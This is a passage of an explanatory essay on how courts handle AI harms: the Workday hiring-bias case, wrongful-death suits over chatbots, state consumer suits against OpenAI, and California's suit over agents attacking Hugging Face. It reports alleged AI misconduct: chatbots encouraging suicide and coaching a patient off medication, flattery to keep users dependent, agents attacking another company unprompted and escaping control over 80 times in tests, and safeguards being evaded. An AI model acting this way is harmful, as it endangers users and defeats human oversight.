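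Anti-discrimination law mainly covers employers, and Workday had not employed or interviewed Mobley. In 2024 Lin ruled that it was not an employment agency either. But she let the case continue on the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, meaning someone who acts on their behalf, because they had handed it part of their hiring.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people over 40 to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 did. In June 2026 she rejected most of Workday's latest attempt to end the case. Workday had argued that California law could not protect applicants for jobs in other states, but according to Duane Morris, Lin let those claims continue because the applicants alleged that Workday designed, trained and ran its screening software in California. She also allowed a claim that the software disadvantages disabled people by using "proxy indicators"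 such as gaps in employment. Illness can cause a gap in a CV, just as shift work can cause the missed appointments in the hospital scheduler's records.

None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates. For claims about race, ethnicity or sex, a common first check is the four-fifths test, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. It divides one group's pass rate at a stage of selection by the pass rate of the most successful group. A result below 0.8 normally counts as evidence of a disadvantage. The table applies the test to invented figures.

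| Situation | White applicants who passed | Black applicants who passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large employer | 300 of 600 (50%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Employer that rejects very few people | 588 of 600 (98%) | 180 of 200 (90%) | 0.92 |
| Small employer | 10 of 20 (50%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Employer X | 480 of 800 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Employer Y | 40 of 200 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 1.00 |
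| X and Y combined | 520 of 1,000 (52%) | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 0.54 |

The large employer would have met the test by passing 80 Black applicants instead of 70. The second employer meets it easily but rejects Black applicants five times as often as white ones. The small employer fails, but one more successful Black applicant would have raised its ratio to 0.8. Courts therefore also ask whether chance could explain a difference.

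The last three rows are directly relevant to Mobley's case. Employer X passes the same share of both groups, and so does Employer Y, but most of the Black applicants applied to Y, which rejects more people. Combining the figures creates a gap that doesn't exist at either employer. In other cases, combining them could hide a gap that does exist at individual employers. So it matters a great deal whether the court treats applicants to many employers as one group.

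The applicants have asked Lin to let them sue as a class over race, sex, age and disability. They argue that Workday used the same screening methods for all its customers, so one court could settle the question for everybody. Workday opposed the request on 10 November 2026 and asked her to break up the age group as well. Its filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises, make these arguments:

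- The three features in dispute came from two different companies, and each customer chose whether and how to use them.
- There is no evidence that the software scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people in the age group.
- The applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.
- Applicants reported the same results from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

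The last argument is weaker than it looks. People who join a lawsuit about rejections will mostly have been rejected everywhere, so their reports cannot show whether the software changed the rejection rate. The lack of evidence about who was scored is a more serious problem for the applicants, who could hardly have known whether they were scored but still have to prove that they were. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, four years after Mobley sued.

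### The families' claims about chatbots

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that they produced chat logs and alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life.

OpenAI denied responsibility. It argued that, to the extent that anything caused his death, it was wholly or partly his own misuse of ChatGPT, including use the company could not have foreseen. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had tried to get around its safeguards. OpenAI has separately acknowledged that these safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

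Causation will be difficult to prove in such cases. OpenAI's 2025 figures indicate that 0.15 per cent of users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week, which would be about 1.35 million people if ChatGPT has 900 million users. Among so many people, some would die whatever a chatbot told them, so someone's use of ChatGPT shortly before death proves very little. But the same figure makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have foreseen vulnerable people using its product. In California, a claimant must show that a defect was a substantial factor in the harm, but not that it was the only cause.

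Courts also have to decide whether product-liability law applies at all. It covers products but generally not services, and OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service". Companies may also rely on the constitutional protection of free speech, or on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. According to National Law Review, the Section 230 defence is unlikely to succeed.

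The clearest early ruling came in a suit that Megan Garcia filed in October 2024, after the death of her 14-year-old son, against Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated the chatbot as a product because Garcia's complaint was about specific features of its design. The judge also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to her son's death.

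Some families are using OpenAI's own rules as evidence. Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents allege that ChatGPT coached her to stop taking her medication and to keep this from her doctors. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports their point that OpenAI's Model Spec does not let users override its rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but gives less force to its guidance on medical advice. They argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build a firm limit and chose not to build one for medical advice.

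This is a clever way to show that a safer design was possible, as many American courts require in design-defect claims, but it does not show that a firm limit would have been better overall. More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week, and a chatbot that refused to discuss prescriptions would also refuse to warn someone that stopping a drug suddenly is dangerous. The argument might also discourage companies from publishing their rules. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and noted that it had since discontinued the model. It had not yet answered the allegations in court.

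By February 2026, a San Francisco court had begun coordinating 12 of the cases against OpenAI, and The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) puts the number at 33 by December. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still finding out whether they could hold the company legally responsible.

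### Why the states rely on consumer law

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October eight more states followed: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The eight coordinated their suits but filed them separately (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They also accuse it of using children's data without proper consent, and Montana adds a claim under its privacy law. The states say the flattery that OpenAI admitted in 2025 was a way of keeping users dependent.

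Oregon sued OpenAI on 17 November. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026) puts the claim at $2.035 billion. Attorney General Dan Rayfield alleges that OpenAI knows ChatGPT is harming children and has misled parents about it. The state also says that the safeguards in the teen version are easy to get around, and that this version did not alert parents when a young user asked about suicide or self-harm. OpenAI says it has built in parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, and it wants industry-wide policies.

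According to KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026), Rayfield said in an interview that no particular incident in Oregon had led to the suit. The Raines needed such an incident to sue. A state suing under consumer law can generally seek penalties by proving that a company made misleading claims, without proving that the product caused a death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases.

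This approach focuses on what the company told people, so a developer that promised nothing about safety would be harder to accuse of deception, even if its chatbot were worse. States can also allege unfair practices, as Oregon does, but courts have more experience judging false advertisements than judging how a chatbot should talk to a 15-year-old.

### When an AI agent does the damage

Nobody can sue, fine or jail a program, so a victim has to find a person or company behind it. That was easy in a small 2024 Canadian case, in which Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and made the airline pay the customer about C$800.

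The Hugging Face attack is a harder case, because the agents were not dealing with customers and nobody had told them to attack another company. OpenAI described it as evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack. In the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

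California alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that the public shares. These claims do not require anyone at OpenAI to have ordered the attack. Similarly, a farmer who leaves a gate open may have to pay for the crops his cattle trample, although he never sent them into the field. Criminal hacking laws fit less well because they usually require a person who intended the break-in.

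If courts accept this reasoning, every warning a company gives about its agents will make it harder for the company to call the next incident a surprise. California notes in its complaint that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. That might justify suing the others too, but it does not answer the claim that OpenAI was careless.

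The investigation has already produced some information. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details of the rest, while OpenAI calls its response to the attack extensive and transparent.

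The financial threat is hard to judge because it depends on how the court counts violations. California seeks $2,500 from each of the two OpenAI organisations for every violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted one violation for each of a million misled users, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and change how it works, and a binding order on testing could matter more than the fine.

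Responsibility will be less clear when agents act for customers. Suppose the woman who asked an agent to sell her father's flat finds that it has accepted half the market price. She gave the instruction, one company sold her the agent, and another trained the model inside it. The two companies would probably use a defence like Workday's claim to be "a software vendor that made none of the decisions". Lin's 2024 ruling suggests that this defence will not always end a case early, but she has not decided whether Workday is liable.

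### Counting the time

The table compares the dates of several disputes.

| Dispute | Harm | Lawsuit | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia's claim against Character Technologies | February 2024 | October 2024 | Settled in January 2026 |
| Wan family's claim against OpenAI | February 2026 | October 2026 | Undecided |
| California's claim over the Hugging Face attack | July 2026 | November 2026 | Undecided |
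| Mobley's claim against Workday | Before February 2023 | February 2023 | Hearing on group claims due in March 2027 |
| State claims against Meta over teenagers' use of social media | Over several years | From October 2023 | Most states settled in August 2026 |

The Raines sued four months after their son's death. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, sued just under six months after his, going by the dates in LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). Filing a lawsuit is therefore much quicker than passing a law, but getting a result in court is not. Garcia's settlement came 23 months after her son's death, while the EU's ban on tools that undress people took effect 11 months after the Grok scandal began. Robodebt ran for four years before a court declared one of its debts unlawful.

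Courts have one advantage over legislatures, which is that they can apply existing law to harm that has already happened, while a new statute usually protects only people harmed later. The AI Act even exempts some products already on the market.

A lawsuit can also change a company's behaviour before any ruling. A month after the Raines sued, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "encouraged" by OpenAI's actions on child safety, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). OpenAI was also facing bad publicity, which may explain some of those actions. If Oregon is right about the safeguards for teenagers, the effect of the lawsuit was limited.

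### Harm that courts never see

Rayfield said at the press conference on his lawsuit that it was "unfortunate" that people needed acts of violence or suicide to open their eyes. Courts mostly act after harm is done. They can order a company to stop a dangerous practice, as California has asked, but someone usually has to show a judge what the practice has already done. The threat of damages is also limited because no company can pay more than it is worth, so it gives too little protection against a catastrophe that would cost many times that amount.

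Settlements get money to victims sooner, but they create no precedent. Geo News' *Meta settles with teen during trial testing claims social media caused depression* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. The next two teenagers with test cases settled or dropped their claims against the companies, and in October Meta settled with two more, one of them after jury selection had begun. Each settlement removed a chance to learn what another jury would decide. But Meta's agreement with the states, worth up to $18 billion, also requires changes to Instagram and Facebook for teenagers across most of the country, a wider reach than most court judgments have.

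Most people never sue. A rejected applicant may not know that software scored her, and her loss may be too small to interest a lawyer. Group claims exist partly for this reason, but they differ in whom they include. People had to opt in to Mobley's age claim, and 15,000 did. A class action for damages normally includes everyone affected unless they opt out, and Workday says the proposed classes would cover millions.

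Some harms are legal. If patient B waits longer at the clinic because she is poor, she probably has no discrimination claim, since American anti-discrimination law does not generally cover income.

### Outcomes that would show existing law is enough

The law can work even when claimants lose. If a court compared Workday's results across groups and found no unlawful gap, it would have properly answered Mobley's claim. Existing law would look inadequate if the case collapsed because nobody could establish whom the software had scored, or because each applicant would have to sue alone over a job worth less than the legal fees.

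In the chatbot cases, a jury would have to read the conversations and decide whether a design defect contributed to a death. An appeal court would then have to decide whether a chatbot is a product, so that later families would not need to argue the point again. If judges dismissed the claims because ChatGPT is a service, or because nobody can trace an answer to a particular design choice, legislators would know which gap to fill. The state suits would be a success if independent testers found that the safeguards for teenagers worked better afterwards, regardless of how much OpenAI paid.

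For agents, the best sign would be a court order that made OpenAI report every loss of control and let outsiders check the reports. The number of incidents could then show whether the order had made testing safer, although a rise in the first year might only mean better reporting.

Any ruling would also have to apply to later technology. OpenAI withdrew the model Bowen Wan used from its consumer app on 13 February 2026, the day after she is reported to have died, so a judgment about that model alone would come too late to protect its users. A ruling would protect users of newer models only if the court explained what a developer must do before letting any chatbot advise people about their medicines.
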